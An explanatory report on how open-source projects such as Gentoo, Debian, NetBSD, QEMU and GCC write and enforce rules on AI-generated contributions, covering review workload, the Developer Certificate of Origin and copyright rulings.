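# Open-source projects' policies on AI-generated contributions and how they are enforced

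## How open-source projects take in outside work, and what AI changed

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute under a public licence. Much of the internet runs on it, and most larger projects accept work from strangers. Since 2024, a growing number have written rules on whether outsiders may use AI to produce that work. In these rules, "AI" nearly always means large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude.

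A contributor is anyone who sends code, documentation, a bug report or a security report to a project. A maintainer is someone with authority to accept or reject those contributions. Volunteers maintain the vast majority of open-source software, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). In a 2023 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60% of respondents called themselves unpaid hobbyists, though a fifth of that group reported some income from the work.

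### From an idea to merged code

Suppose a user finds that a photo program crashes on file names with accents. She can just open an issue, a public entry in the project's tracker that reports a bug or asks for a change. If she wants to fix the bug herself and the project is on GitHub, the dominant hosting platform, she follows the steps in GitHub's *About pull requests*. She makes her own copy of the code (a fork), edits it, and saves the edits as one or more commits, each with a short message explaining the change. The message may end in labelled lines called commit trailers, such as "Signed-off-by:" followed by a name. Then she opens a pull request (PR), a proposal that the project merge her change into its own code. The Linux kernel takes changes by email instead. In both cases, someone has to review the change before it is merged.

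Next, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds the program with the proposed change and runs the project's test suite on it. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, no person spends time on a PR until it has passed all 200 CI jobs. But tests only catch problems that somebody thought to test for, and they don't show whether the project wants the feature.

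Outsiders typically cannot write to a project's code directly, so a maintainer reviews each change they propose. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) describes how maintainers check whether the code is correct and whether it fits the project's conventions, design and architecture. They also consider the contributor's reputation and responsiveness. Usually the maintainer asks for alterations, and the contributor revises the code until the maintainer merges or closes the pull request. After a merge, the contributor may never return, but the maintainers keep the code and have to fix any bugs that surface in it, even years later.

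### From a private report to a public CVE

Security flaws are reported privately instead, because a public description of an unfixed flaw is useful to attackers. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sets out the steps. The reporter contacts the project by email or through a form on the hosting platform. The project acknowledges the report within a day or two, then assesses it by trying to reproduce the behaviour and deciding whether it is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug, a feature request, or the program working as intended.

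If the flaw is real, the reporter and the project agree on an embargo, a period in which both keep it secret. One mailing list allows at most 14 days; Google's policy sets a 90-day deadline. A few trusted people write and test the fix in private. They also request a CVE identifier, a public number that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability, from an organisation authorised to assign one under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). On the agreed day, the project releases the fix and publishes the details. Some projects have also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report vulnerabilities.

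Maintainers can drop a false report once they have assessed it, but the assessment is much of the work. Each AI-generated report to curl took hours to validate, according to GitHub's February 2026 post *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. Secrecy adds to the burden. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, worried most about maintainers who handle such reports alone and don't know how common fabricated ones have become.

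### What the process took for granted

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, identify the assumptions behind how open-source projects take in outside work: that a patch has a human author who understands it, that somebody can vouch for its authorship, and that the contributor has put in enough effort to justify the reviewer's attention.

Contributors need to understand their code because reviewers ask about it, for example why a function locks a file. Even mistakes were useful to reviewers. A mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) recalled being able to see from a patch what had confused its author, and complained that language models hide such gaps in understanding. Lamb, who helps maintain the query engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that he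 used to put newcomers first because the project needed people to write code and teaching them was an investment in the community. His review comments now often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he doubts that anyone learns from the exchange.

Vouching for authorship is both a legal and a social matter. Projects want to know a contribution's provenance (where the code came from and who holds rights in it), and many rely on a signed statement from the contributor.

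Effort served as an unplanned filter. Writing a plausible patch meant first learning something about the project, so people who were not serious mostly gave up. GitHub concedes that this also shut out people with good ideas, and many projects had spent years trying to lower the barrier to attract more contributors. That goal was manageable while each contribution still took its sender an evening or a weekend.

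Language models weakened all three assumptions at once. The rules distinguish AI-assisted work, which a person writes with a model's help, from AI-generated work, which a model mostly writes, though projects draw the line in different places. Some rules also single out autonomous agents, AI systems that open PRs or issues without a person approving each step. Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-quality output that people submit in bulk with little checking.

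### Minutes to write, an hour to review

The invented figures below illustrate the effect on a review queue. They describe one maintainer who has ten hours a week for review and takes submissions in the order they arrive.

| | Writing is slow | Writing is fast, quality mixed | Writing is fast, quality high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write one PR | 8 hours | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time to review one PR | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
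| PRs arriving each week | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, worth merging | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| PRs reviewed each week | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| PRs merged each week | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Queue after ten weeks | 0 | 200 | 200 |

In the middle column, the project receives nine good PRs a week, up from six, but merges half as many as before because the maintainer spends most of their ten hours on the other twenty-one. Someone who submits a PR in week ten waits about twenty weeks for a reply. The right-hand column matters more for judging rules in late 2026. Every submission there is worth having and the project merges more than it ever did, but the queue still grows by twenty PRs a week. Better models reduce the time lost to poor submissions, but they do little about a backlog of good ones unless they also shorten the review.

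Models have become much better. de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the PRs to his terminal library now involve AI, and says that over the past year AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. Lamb, writing a month earlier, was still overwhelmed by the number and size of the contributions he received, and had seen individual contributors send ten or more PRs in a day. The two accounts are compatible because better submissions help a project that receives a modest number of them, while the maintainers of a crowded project run out of time even if the submissions improve.

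The measured increase in pull requests (PRs) is smaller than the word "flood" suggests. Afroz and colleagues projected trends from 2023 and 2024 into 2025 for 294 popular repositories, then compared the projection with what happened. PRs ran 6.8% above the projection, or about 520 extra a week, which averages fewer than two per project. Nearly all of the extra PRs came from people who contributed more than once. The share of one-time contributors' PRs that maintainers merged fell 18% below the projection. The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in 2025, and its data end before the year in which complaints peaked.

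For a narrower count in 2026, Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for PRs with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. They found 62 from January, 342 from May, and nearly as many from each of June and July. Only 76 repositories had any, and two of those accounted for 42% of the total. The search misses bad PRs that maintainers closed without labeling them, so the true number must be higher. Part of the rise may also come from wider use of the label. Both studies suggest that the burden falls very unevenly, which helps explain why some projects have adopted bans while others see no need for a rule.

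Some projects also use AI to review contributions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examined projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025 and found that their overall burden went up. Pull requests from people went through faster, but those from bots took longer to review and merge, and submissions rose sharply after adoption. The reviewing models of 2025 were weaker than today's, so the time savings may be larger now. The rise in submissions is harder to attribute to weak models, because a project that responds faster is more attractive to contributors.

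### The Developer Certificate of Origin

Several of the strictest rules depend on a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). In the early 2000s, the company SCO Group claimed that the Linux kernel contained its code without permission. The kernel's developers responded with a written record of who had submitted what and by what right, which LinuxDevices' *Linux kernel hackers must now sign patches* (2004) reported that May. The DCO came out of this response. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* reproduces the current version, 1.1, in full. By contributing, a person certifies that at least one of the first three clauses is true, without having to say which, and accepts the fourth.

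- Clause (a) covers one's own work. I created the contribution "in whole or in part", and I am entitled to offer it under the open-source licence that the file names.
- Clause (b) covers work built on someone else's. To the best of my knowledge the earlier work is under a suitable open-source licence, and that licence gives me the right to submit it, with any changes, under the same licence (or another, where I have permission).
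- Clause (c) covers passing things on. Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave me the contribution directly, and I have not modified it.
- Clause (d) concerns the record. I understand that the project and my contribution are public, and that the project may keep and redistribute the record of it indefinitely, including my name and other personal details.

The contributor signs by adding the trailer "Signed-off-by:" with a name and email address to each commit. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, adds the line on request. A bot can reject a PR that lacks the line, but it can't check whether the statement behind it is true. The DCO is a one-way assertion by an individual, not a contract or a licence, and its value to a project depends on that individual knowing where the code came from.

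Clause (b) is qualified by the contributor's knowledge, while clause (a) states the right to submit as fact. Both are written for a contributor who either wrote the code or can name its source, and projects disagree on whether a person can honestly sign for code that a model generated.

### What a project can do

A project under this pressure can ban AI-generated work. It can allow such work on conditions, such as requiring contributors to understand and test the code or to follow a disclosure rule, which requires them to say whether, and sometimes how, they used AI. It can limit who may submit work, whether or not they used AI. Or it can hold every submission to its existing standards. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found three distinct outlooks among 67 prominent projects and communities, which were banning AI-generated work, allowing it on conditions, and reaffirming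 existing standards. A project can combine limits on who may submit with any of these.

The main events so far, largely from the accounts of RedMonk and Chiang, run as follows.

- April 2024: Gentoo, a Linux distribution, bans AI-generated contributions. NetBSD, another operating system, follows with a rule that such code needs prior written approval from its core team.
- May 2025: curl adds a checkbox on which people reporting vulnerabilities must disclose AI use.
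- August 2025: Ghostty, a terminal program, makes disclosure mandatory in PRs.
- January 2026: Ghostty restricts AI-generated contributions to its maintainers and to issues they have accepted. The drawing tool tldraw starts closing all outside PRs automatically. curl ends its bug bounty on the 31st.
- February 2026: GitHub announces that projects can now reserve PRs for approved collaborators or switch them off.
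- June 2026: GitHub (2026) lets projects cap the number of PRs an outsider may have open at once. Twelve days later it lets them reserve issues for collaborators too.
- October 2026: GitHub adds automatic exemptions from the cap, for older accounts and for people whose PRs a project has merged before.
- By November 2026: Codeberg, a non-profit rival to GitHub, has changed its terms of service to ban contributions that language models generate, as Raskin and colleagues report.

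## Gentoo: a ban on grounds of copyright, quality and ethics

Gentoo's volunteers build their Linux distribution by packaging programs from other projects, called upstream projects, to work together as one operating system. For each program they write an ebuild, a script with instructions for downloading, compiling and installing it.

Michał Górny (2024), in *RFC*, a request for comments sent to Gentoo's developer mailing list on 27 February, proposed forbidding the use of ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and similar tools for anything people make for Gentoo, including ebuilds, code, documentation, messages and bug reports. Before the vote, sixteen people wrote back in support and six argued against an outright ban. One supporter liked taking a clear position before the problem really reached Gentoo, so the rule was partly preventive. Sam James, who like Górny sat on Gentoo's elected Council, admitted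 that his dislike of the subject wasn't very rational, but wrote that AI spam had worn volunteers out and that it was reasonable for them to want no more of it.

The Gentoo Council discussed the proposal on 10 March but postponed it because nobody had written a specific motion and the members did not agree enough to vote on one (Gentoo Council, 2024). Górny posted proposed wording on 21 March and noted, when he submitted it for the next meeting, that it had drawn no replies (Górny, 2024, *Council meeting 2024-04-14*). On 14 April, six of the seven members attended, and all six voted for it (Gentoo Council, 2024, meeting summary).

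### What the rule covers

The rule forbids contributing "any content that has been created with the assistance of" AI tools for natural language processing. On a plain reading, this bans an ebuild written by hand if Copilot completed two of its lines, so Gentoo doesn't distinguish between AI-assisted and AI-generated work. Górny explained in a note accompanying the motion that it covers all GPTs, the type of model behind ChatGPT and Copilot, but not more specific uses of machine learning.

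Harder cases came up on the mailing list. Matt Jolly, a Gentoo developer, asked about a contributor who has a model summarise a topic and then writes the feature unaided. Eli Schwartz thought this was obviously fine, since learning from a text does not make one's code a copy of it. Ulrich Mueller, another Council member, asked whether translation tools such as DeepL were allowed. Górny suspected that their makers had trained them on copyrighted translations too. James would have accepted exceptions for polishing commit messages and for tools that draw only on openly licensed code, but he didn't know how to word a policy that allowed only those. The Council adopted a text with neither exception, and James voted for it.

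The ban exempts upstream software, even if its authors used AI. Górny's reason was that Gentoo can't do much about how other projects work. Banning such software would also leave a distribution with little to package. When a Debian developer proposed a rule in 2026 that would have covered upstream code, a reply on Debian's mailing list (2026) objected that it would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers), along with everything that depends on them. People may also package AI software for Gentoo, provided they don't use AI to do the packaging.

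The exemption limits what the ban can achieve. In Debian's debate, one participant cited Gentoo as a distribution that banned AI to protect its stability. wRAR (2026), a Debian developer, replied that most of the software that runs on a user's machine comes from upstream projects, which Gentoo's policy explicitly exempts.

The Council can revisit the rule if somebody makes a case for a tool "that does not pose copyright, ethical and quality concerns". The tool must meet all three conditions, so a model that writes flawless ebuilds would still fail if its training data raised doubts. Several members said at the vote that they did not mean the policy to be permanent, at least in its current form. The day after, Jérôme Carretero suggested on the list that an acceptable tool might be open-source software, trained on openly licensed data by a process that others can repeat exactly, with a person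 reviewing and labeling its output. The leading commercial models of 2026 would fail the first two tests, because their makers publish neither the models nor the training data.

### Copyright

Górny's first argument was that companies train language models on huge amounts of copyrighted material, so the models might produce text that Gentoo cannot legally use. James added that this would also put anyone who builds a product on Gentoo at risk.

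Rich Freeman replied to Górny that Gentoo already covered this by having contributors sign its version of the Developer Certificate of Origin, which people shouldn't sign for code they can't vouch for, whatever its source. Mueller agreed that the certificate and the ban overlapped but wanted the ban as a clarification. Kenton Groombridge thought users of AI tools could hardly ever check what they were certifying, even if they knew enough to worry about it.

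Jolly wanted to see how the courts ruled before banning useful tools. James answered that people facing a legal risk normally hold back until the risk is clear. Freeman himself made one of the better arguments for caution. He wrote that whatever the courts decided about ownership, a project could be dragged into disputes over boilerplate code that needed a lot of cleaning up anyway, and even winning might cost more than the code was worth. NetBSD and QEMU base their bans on this legal risk, and their legal reasoning is more detailed.

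### Quality, then and now

Górny conceded that a language model could help someone who was careful enough, but he objected that Gentoo couldn't rely on all its contributors to know the risks. The quality ground therefore rests on two claims, that models often produced convincing nonsense and that people would not always notice it.

Arthur Zamarin, who later helped with the wording of the motion, had tested the first claim. He tried to teach a model the ebuild format by adding documentation to the prompt, which grew enormous. For one kind of Python package, the result was about as good as the blank template that Gentoo's text-editor plug-in provides. For four other kinds, he got garbage. The model invented a processor architecture called "intel80386", put web addresses where patches belonged, and got the software licence right about 60% of the time. Zamarin supported banning such ebuilds until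 somebody found a prompt that worked, when Gentoo might reopen the discussion. Zoltan Puskas, who used a version of Copilot tuned on a large private code base, found it acceptable for completing a single line. Over several lines it made subtle mistakes, and checking its output took longer than using a template.

Robin Johnson, who disclosed that he worked for a company that rents out computing power for AI, disputed this. He thought the best AI systems at the time could probably write ebuilds with fewer violations of Gentoo's standards than most contributors, if they were given the errors found by automatic checks. He also asked Górny how good the output would have to be to resolve the concern, and proposed some tests, including that the code demonstrably works and that it lists no nonexistent dependencies. The adopted rule doesn't include a quality threshold.

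The evidence about models is now out of date. Zamarin described his trial in February 2024. By 2026 de Icaza, the maintainer of SwiftTerm, had seen AI fixes go from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. The phrase "convincing nonsense" no longer fairly describes what a good model writes.

For a volunteer project, though, a change that is roughly right still needs a full review, because the maintainer can't know beforehand where the errors are. Quality also depends on the contributor. Someone who reads and tests the output and discards the failures should send far better work than someone who uses a cheaper model and doesn't care to check. Gentoo would also want to know how AI-written ebuilds compare with those newcomers write by hand.

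The remaining claim is about how people use models, and better models weaken it less. Puskas had warned that developers who trust a model too much leave the checking to their reviewers. Jolly and Freeman accepted that this happens but thought a ban was the wrong response. Freeman said contributors are responsible for what they paste from a model, just as they are for what they paste from a random website. Jolly suggested guidelines instead of a ban, such as not using generated code that one doesn't understand.

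Jolly also had a personal objection. He was recovering from a repetitive strain injury and didn't know whether he would ever type normally again, and having a model fill in routine code let him put his effort elsewhere. Schwartz was not persuaded, arguing that dictation software helps people get their own words down, whereas a language model also supplies the words. That may answer the copyright concern, but it does little for someone who would contribute less under the ban. Another participant raised the case of people with poor English who use ChatGPT for documentation and disclose it. Górny replied that helping them write the text from scratch would take less effort than untangling the model's version, and that they might not be able to tell whether that version made sense. His claim about effort is much harder to defend with current models.

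Peter Böhm, a moderator of Gentoo's forum, supported the ban in the thread for a reason unrelated to quality, and his argument has held up unusually well. He described a chatbot that had posted 76 times in a single day. Experienced colleagues told him that the existing rules covered it, because chatbots usually couldn't write an acceptable post. Böhm pointed out that once one could, the forum would have no grounds to remove it without an explicit prohibition.

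### Ethics

The third ground was the conduct of AI companies. Górny accused them of caring about neither copyright nor people, and blamed the AI boom for wasted energy, layoffs, the exploitation of IT workers, spam and scams. He thought "made by real people" would be a good addition to Gentoo's list of advantages.

Some of those who wanted the ban were uneasy about citing ethics. Marek Szuba agreed with the ethical point but would have left it out of the reasons because Gentoo had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a comparison James found unhelpful. Zamarin thought many companies were using AI as an excuse for layoffs that had more to do with tighter budgets. Freeman opposed taking any stand at all. He wrote that Gentoo's Social Contract already set out its ethics, and that even if 90% of contributors agreed on an issue, a project that kept excluding the other 10% would eventually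 have almost no one left.

The liveliest dispute was about energy. Gentoo is known for having users compile programs on their own machines, while most distributions supply them ready-made. A participant called Duncan thought this left Gentoo poorly placed to accuse anyone of wasting electricity. When Górny asked for numbers, Duncan had none, but he maintained that more efficient alternatives to Gentoo plainly existed. Schwartz replied that Gentoo had offered ready-made packages since December 2023, and that one needn't be as efficient as possible to criticise something that uses vastly more energy. Johnson estimated that developing all four sizes of Facebook's LLaMA model took 2,638 megawatt-hours, roughly what 118 average Americans use in a year. That is little energy for a model that many people share, but the estimate excludes the energy used to run the model and covers an early generation.

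A machine-learning engineer on the list also objected that a blanket ban puts decent tools at a disadvantage, citing translation models that universities had vetted and Mozilla used. The revisit clause partly addresses this objection, since anyone may make the case for a particular tool.

Improvements in AI hardly weaken Gentoo's ethical reason for the ban, because if supporting AI companies is wrong, it remains wrong when their models write excellent code. The argument's weaknesses are that it is persuasive only to people who already share that judgement, and that Gentoo still distributes upstream software written with these companies' tools.

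### Enforcement and the move to Codeberg

James supported the proposal but worried that it was "slightly performative", because Gentoo couldn't enforce it and would depend on people's honesty. Górny agreed about enforcement because he doubted that anyone could reliably detect AI-written contributions, and he didn't want Gentoo to hunt for them even if it could. He wanted the policy to state that the project didn't want such work and to ask people kindly not to send it. Schwartz responded to the objection that abusers would ignore the rule by saying that it was for people acting in good faith, and that telling them what not to do would reduce the number of poor contributions.

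The motion contains no penalty and no procedure for checking. Anyone who quietly breaks the rule and submits decent work goes undetected, so nobody knows how well people comply. External contributors made 12,812 commits to the main repository in 2024, up from 10,708 the year before, according to LWN's *2024 in retrospect (Gentoo News)*. The rule was in force for a little over eight months of that year, and the increase might have been larger or smaller without it.

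In January 2026 Gentoo announced that it would move from GitHub to Codeberg. It hosts its own main repositories but had relied on GitHub for public copies and pull requests. It has since opened repositories on Codeberg as part of what it calls a gradual migration. Gentoo gave GitHub Copilot as the reason for leaving, according to heise online's *Too much Copilot*. The move doesn't make violations of the ban easier to detect, but it is consistent with the ban, since GitHub offers contributors a tool that Gentoo forbids them to use and Codeberg has also turned against AI-generated work.

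The rule seems not to have changed. zyxhere (2025) quoted the original wording on another project's mailing list in August 2025. The Gentoo Council (2026) agendas for 8 February and 8 March had no items on AI apart from the unfinished move to Codeberg.

### Debian votes on the same arguments

Debian, a much larger distribution, considered nearly the same case more than two years later and decided the other way. In February 2026, *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions* (Nussbaum, 2026) presented a draft that would allow AI-assisted work. One person replying on the list (2026) complained that Nussbaum was minimising the ethical issues and that AI companies were trying to make everyone complicit in their behaviour. When Debian's developers voted, from 15 to 28 August, they had eight proposals to rank, plus "None of the above".

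Matthias Geiger's proposal for a ban in Debian drew on Gentoo's policy and gave copyright, quality and ethics among its reasons. Like Gentoo, he exempted upstream software and relied on good faith. He also argued, as Górny had not, that newcomers who depend on a model never learn how Debian works and so can't replace the experienced people who burn out. On ethics, he complained that AI companies collecting training data had overloaded Debian's own public websites and made some unreachable. He repeated the older argument about quality, expecting generated packages to mix conventions from different decades and to contain "imaginary copyright". Of the three sources he cited for the inaccuracy of language models, one dates from 2023 and another from 2025.

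Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the results below. Each pair of figures shows how many voters ranked the proposal above and below the alternative.

| Proposal | Against "None of the above" | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI-assisted contributions | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Allow them on conditions, including disclosure (Nussbaum) | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| Reject AI as far as practical; require disclosure | 176–230 | 127–272 |
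| Accept them for Debian's own work, marked as such | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Responsible use, under the same standards as other work | 281–126 | winner |
| Discourage AI; leave the choice to contributors | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| Ban AI output, but allow AI as a research aid | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Discourage AI because of the climate | 225–176 | 154–244 |

The ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have amended Debian's Social Contract, but it would have failed under a simple majority too. Under the winning text, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI and takes no position on who owns a model's output. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit. Debian encourages them to disclose AI use but does not require it. Contributors must not give confidential material, such as unpublished security flaws, to outside AI services without permission, and should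 discuss mass automated changes before making them. Freeman had similarly argued in Gentoo's thread that existing standards and personal responsibility were enough.

In Debian's vote, more developers ranked the climate proposal above "None of the above" than below it, and the same was true of the narrower ban on AI output. Many voters evidently shared some of Gentoo's worries but still preferred a rule that left the decision to each contributor.

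Gentoo and Debian differed in two ways that are hard to separate. Six Council members made Gentoo's decision, while Debian (2026) counted 425 votes. The tools had also become better and more familiar by August 2026. Nussbaum wrote that many Debian contributors found them helpful, and another proposer called a ban unenforceable because the practice was "here to stay". In Gentoo's 2024 thread, Jolly had been almost alone in saying he needed AI for his work.

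## NetBSD and QEMU: bans because the code's origin cannot be certified

Copyright was one of three grounds for Gentoo's ban, but nearly the only one for NetBSD's and QEMU's. NetBSD and QEMU each attached their AI rule to an older rule about where code comes from. NetBSD's AI rule dates from May 2024. QEMU's ban lasted from June 2025 until December 2026, when the project began to accept small amounts of AI-generated code.

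### NetBSD presumes the code is tainted

NetBSD has a very permissive license that allows reuse even in proprietary products, so its developers have to keep out code with stricter terms. Their commit guidelines, which bind everyone who can write to the main repository, already forbade "tainted" code. According to Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024), this originally meant any code the committer had not written, and the concern was licensing.

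Committers could still clear such code. Under the older wording, which NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) reproduces beside the new paragraph, they had to check that the licence allowed import and free distribution, and ask the authors whether the work was entirely theirs and whether they had copied any of it. Under the new paragraph, code from a large language model "is presumed to be tainted code", and nobody may commit it without prior written approval from core, the small group that leads the project.

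The presumption makes sense because the older checks depended on an author who could answer questions. Asking a model whether it has reproduced somebody's function doesn't give a reliable answer, and the person who prompted it usually doesn't know.

This rule differs from a flat ban because a presumption can be rebutted. For example, a developer with a model trained only on code under NetBSD's own licence could put the case to core, and core could agree without changing the rule. The decision would rest with a few people who answer for the whole project, and there would be a written record in case of a later dispute. But the paragraph contains no criteria for approval, so for anyone using an ordinary commercial model it works much like a ban. It is unclear whether core has ever approved anything.

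### QEMU's argument from the certificate

QEMU imitates a complete computer, so an operating system built for one kind of machine can run on another. Cloud providers also use it to run many virtual machines on one server. In November 2023 Daniel Berrangé, a maintainer employed by Red Hat, proposed banning AI-generated code. He wrote that the project's lack of a stated position so far amounted to tacit acceptance, and that he was "anti-risk" rather than opposed to the tools. The new page on code provenance was added on 16 June 2025, according to OpenBMC's copy of the project's history.

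The ban in QEMU's *Code provenance* depends on the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The argument runs as follows.

1. Every contributor must sign the DCO.
2. To sign it honestly, they must "fully understand the copyright and license status" of the patch.
3. The copyright and licence status of a model's output is unsettled.
4. So nobody can honestly sign for a patch that contains such output, and the project declines it.

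Two points support the third step. First, training data commonly includes large amounts of material under restrictive terms, and even a model trained only on open-source code would have learned from code under many licences, some of which conflict with QEMU's. (The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, is generally thought incompatible with version 2 of the GPL, which covers QEMU as a whole.) Second, in *docs*, the patch proposing QEMU's ban, Berrangé objected that vendors have an inherent conflict of interest when they tell users they can license the output as they like.

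The second step is the weak one because it goes further than the DCO. Clause (b) of the DCO asks contributors to vouch for the earlier work's licence only as far as they know. QEMU's policy also discusses only clauses (b) and (c), though someone who has reworked a model's output might sign under clause (a), as the author of part of it. Clause (a) makes no allowance for what the contributor doesn't know. Still, if nobody owns the output and it copies nothing, no one has grounds to object and the contributor's statement is true. The argument then depends on whether a contributor can know that the model copied nothing.

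Maintainers could decline a patch if they knew or suspected that AI had produced some of it. Contributors could use AI for research, debugging and static analysis (checking code without running it) if they kept the output out of their patches. The policy also exempted tools that rewrite code by fixed rules, such as a search-and-replace script, because the user specifies exactly what the tools change.

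The ban did not cover bug reports. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) asked people to be open about AI use and to trim the text before filing a report. One reporter had filed 120 plausible-looking issues within minutes. Nearly half of the open confidential reports concerned parts of QEMU that hardly anyone maintains, so nobody was likely to look at them.

In *docs*, Hrdina proposed QEMU's policy text for libvirt, a toolkit for managing virtual machines, changing little more than the project's name. Yang and colleagues list provenance and licensing among seven concerns that recur across the projects they studied.

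### Training, copying and ownership

Debates about AI and copyright often mix up three questions: whether companies infringe copyright when they train models on other people's work, whether a model's output can copy protected code, and whether anyone can own the output.

American judges began ruling in 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted work is legal. In February, a judge in Delaware ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* against a company that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a non-generative search tool. In June, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company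 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but warned that authors with better evidence of market harm could win. These are trial-court rulings, which don't bind other judges, and none concerned software.

Whether a model was trained legally matters less for someone signing the DCO than the question's prominence suggests. A company that broke the law in training a model is liable for that, but this doesn't mean every function the model writes is a copy. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that users had received infringing text.

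The two issues would be linked if all output counted as a derived work of the training data. In *RFC111 AI/LLM tool policy*, Troxel (2026) wanted GDAL, a geographic data library, to keep a warning that the law on this is unsettled. Chhabria had dismissed a sweeping version of the theory in 2023 because the writers suing Meta had not shown that the outputs contained any of their writing, but that reasoning does not cover outputs that do contain someone's work.

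QEMU's argument depends on copying. Under American law, not knowing about the copying is no defence to infringement, though it can reduce the damages. A participant in a July 2026 discussion among developers of GHC (2026), the main Haskell compiler, similarly thought it far from settled that a contributor would be safe if a model produced code very similar to somebody else's that the contributor had never seen.

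Courts have ruled differently on copied output. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers claimed that Copilot had stripped the licence notices from their code. A federal judge in California ruled against them in 2024 because they had not shown output identical to their code. In November 2025 a court in Munich held OpenAI liable after ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court also treated the lyrics memorised in the model as copies.

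*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on completing functions taken from open-source projects. Even for the best models, between 0.88% and 2.01% of the results resembled existing code so closely that independent creation was implausible. Most of the models also failed to give the right licence for the code they reproduced, especially when it was a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms.

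If those low rates carried over to a project that accepted 100 AI-written functions, the chance of at least one close copy would be between 59% and 87%. They may not carry over, because the test asked for functions that already existed, which encourages recall, whereas a model has less memorised code to draw on for a fix deep inside QEMU. The models tested are also more than two generations old, and it isn't clear whether newer ones copy less because they reason better or more because they have memorised more.

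The law on ownership is clearer, at least in the United States. In March 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The US Copyright Office had taken the same view that January. According to the summary of the Office's report in lechynte's *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026), a person who directs the expressive elements can own work made with AI, but prompts alone are unlikely to be enough.

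This matters most to copyleft projects, because they use copyright to enforce their terms. It was central when the developers of GCC, the GNU project's compiler, discussed their own policy. A draft described on the GCC mailing list in April (GCC, 2026) would have excluded all generated code, on the grounds that a model cannot sign the DCO because its output isn't copyrightable. The music-programming project Strudel adopted a ban in October. One argument in its policy, published in *Humane post-AI policy for live coding software development* (McLean, 2026), is that work without a copyright holder cannot be licensed under the GPL or its stricter variant, the AGPL.

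That argument is weaker than it seems, because nobody needs permission to use material that nobody owns, and programmers have long put public-domain code into GPL programs. The project does lose the power to enforce its licence over those lines. A few such lines hardly matter in a program that people mostly wrote, but if models wrote most of it, a company could copy those parts into a closed product without any obligation under the licence. The loss is smaller for NetBSD, which already lets companies use its code in closed products.

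### Replies to the argument

People also copy code without realising it. A programmer may reproduce a function from a former job, and QEMU still accepts his signature. This objection to the second step defeats any demand for certainty, since no contributor could meet one. But the two cases still differ, because the programmer knows where he used to work and what he had open on his screen, and can answer when a maintainer asks. Someone submitting a model's output can only search for matches afterwards. GitHub offers a setting that blocks Copilot suggestions matching public code, which reduces the difference, but such a filter can easily miss a copy with changed names and structure.

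Another objection to the third step applies to only part of what models write. Copyright protects original expression, so a renamed variable or an obvious three-line fix may not be copyrightable. QEMU already accepts this reasoning for human reviewers, who don't have to sign for trivial snippets they suggest because the snippets can be considered outside copyright.

GCC's *AI Policy*, which the compiler's steering committee announced in July 2026, uses the same idea. GCC declines "legally significant" contributions that include or derive from a model's output, but maintainers may accept insignificant ones if contributors mark them. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* puts the threshold at around 15 lines. That figure is a GNU rule of thumb, and a court could find a shorter passage original or a longer one routine. Guix, a GNU package manager, considered but did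 not adopt a test based on creativity instead of length, which would have allowed mechanical conversions. The reply works for routine code and gives a project a sound reason to permit small changes, but it doesn't help with a new device driver.

Vendors' indemnities are the weakest answer. Microsoft, for example, has promised since 2023 to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output if they keep its safeguards on. The DCO argument stands, because a contributor whose legal costs are covered still doesn't know where the code came from. The promise addresses only QEMU's unwillingness to take the risk, and it protects only the customer who bought the service. A volunteer project that merges the customer's patch and the people who redistribute the program are not parties to the contract.

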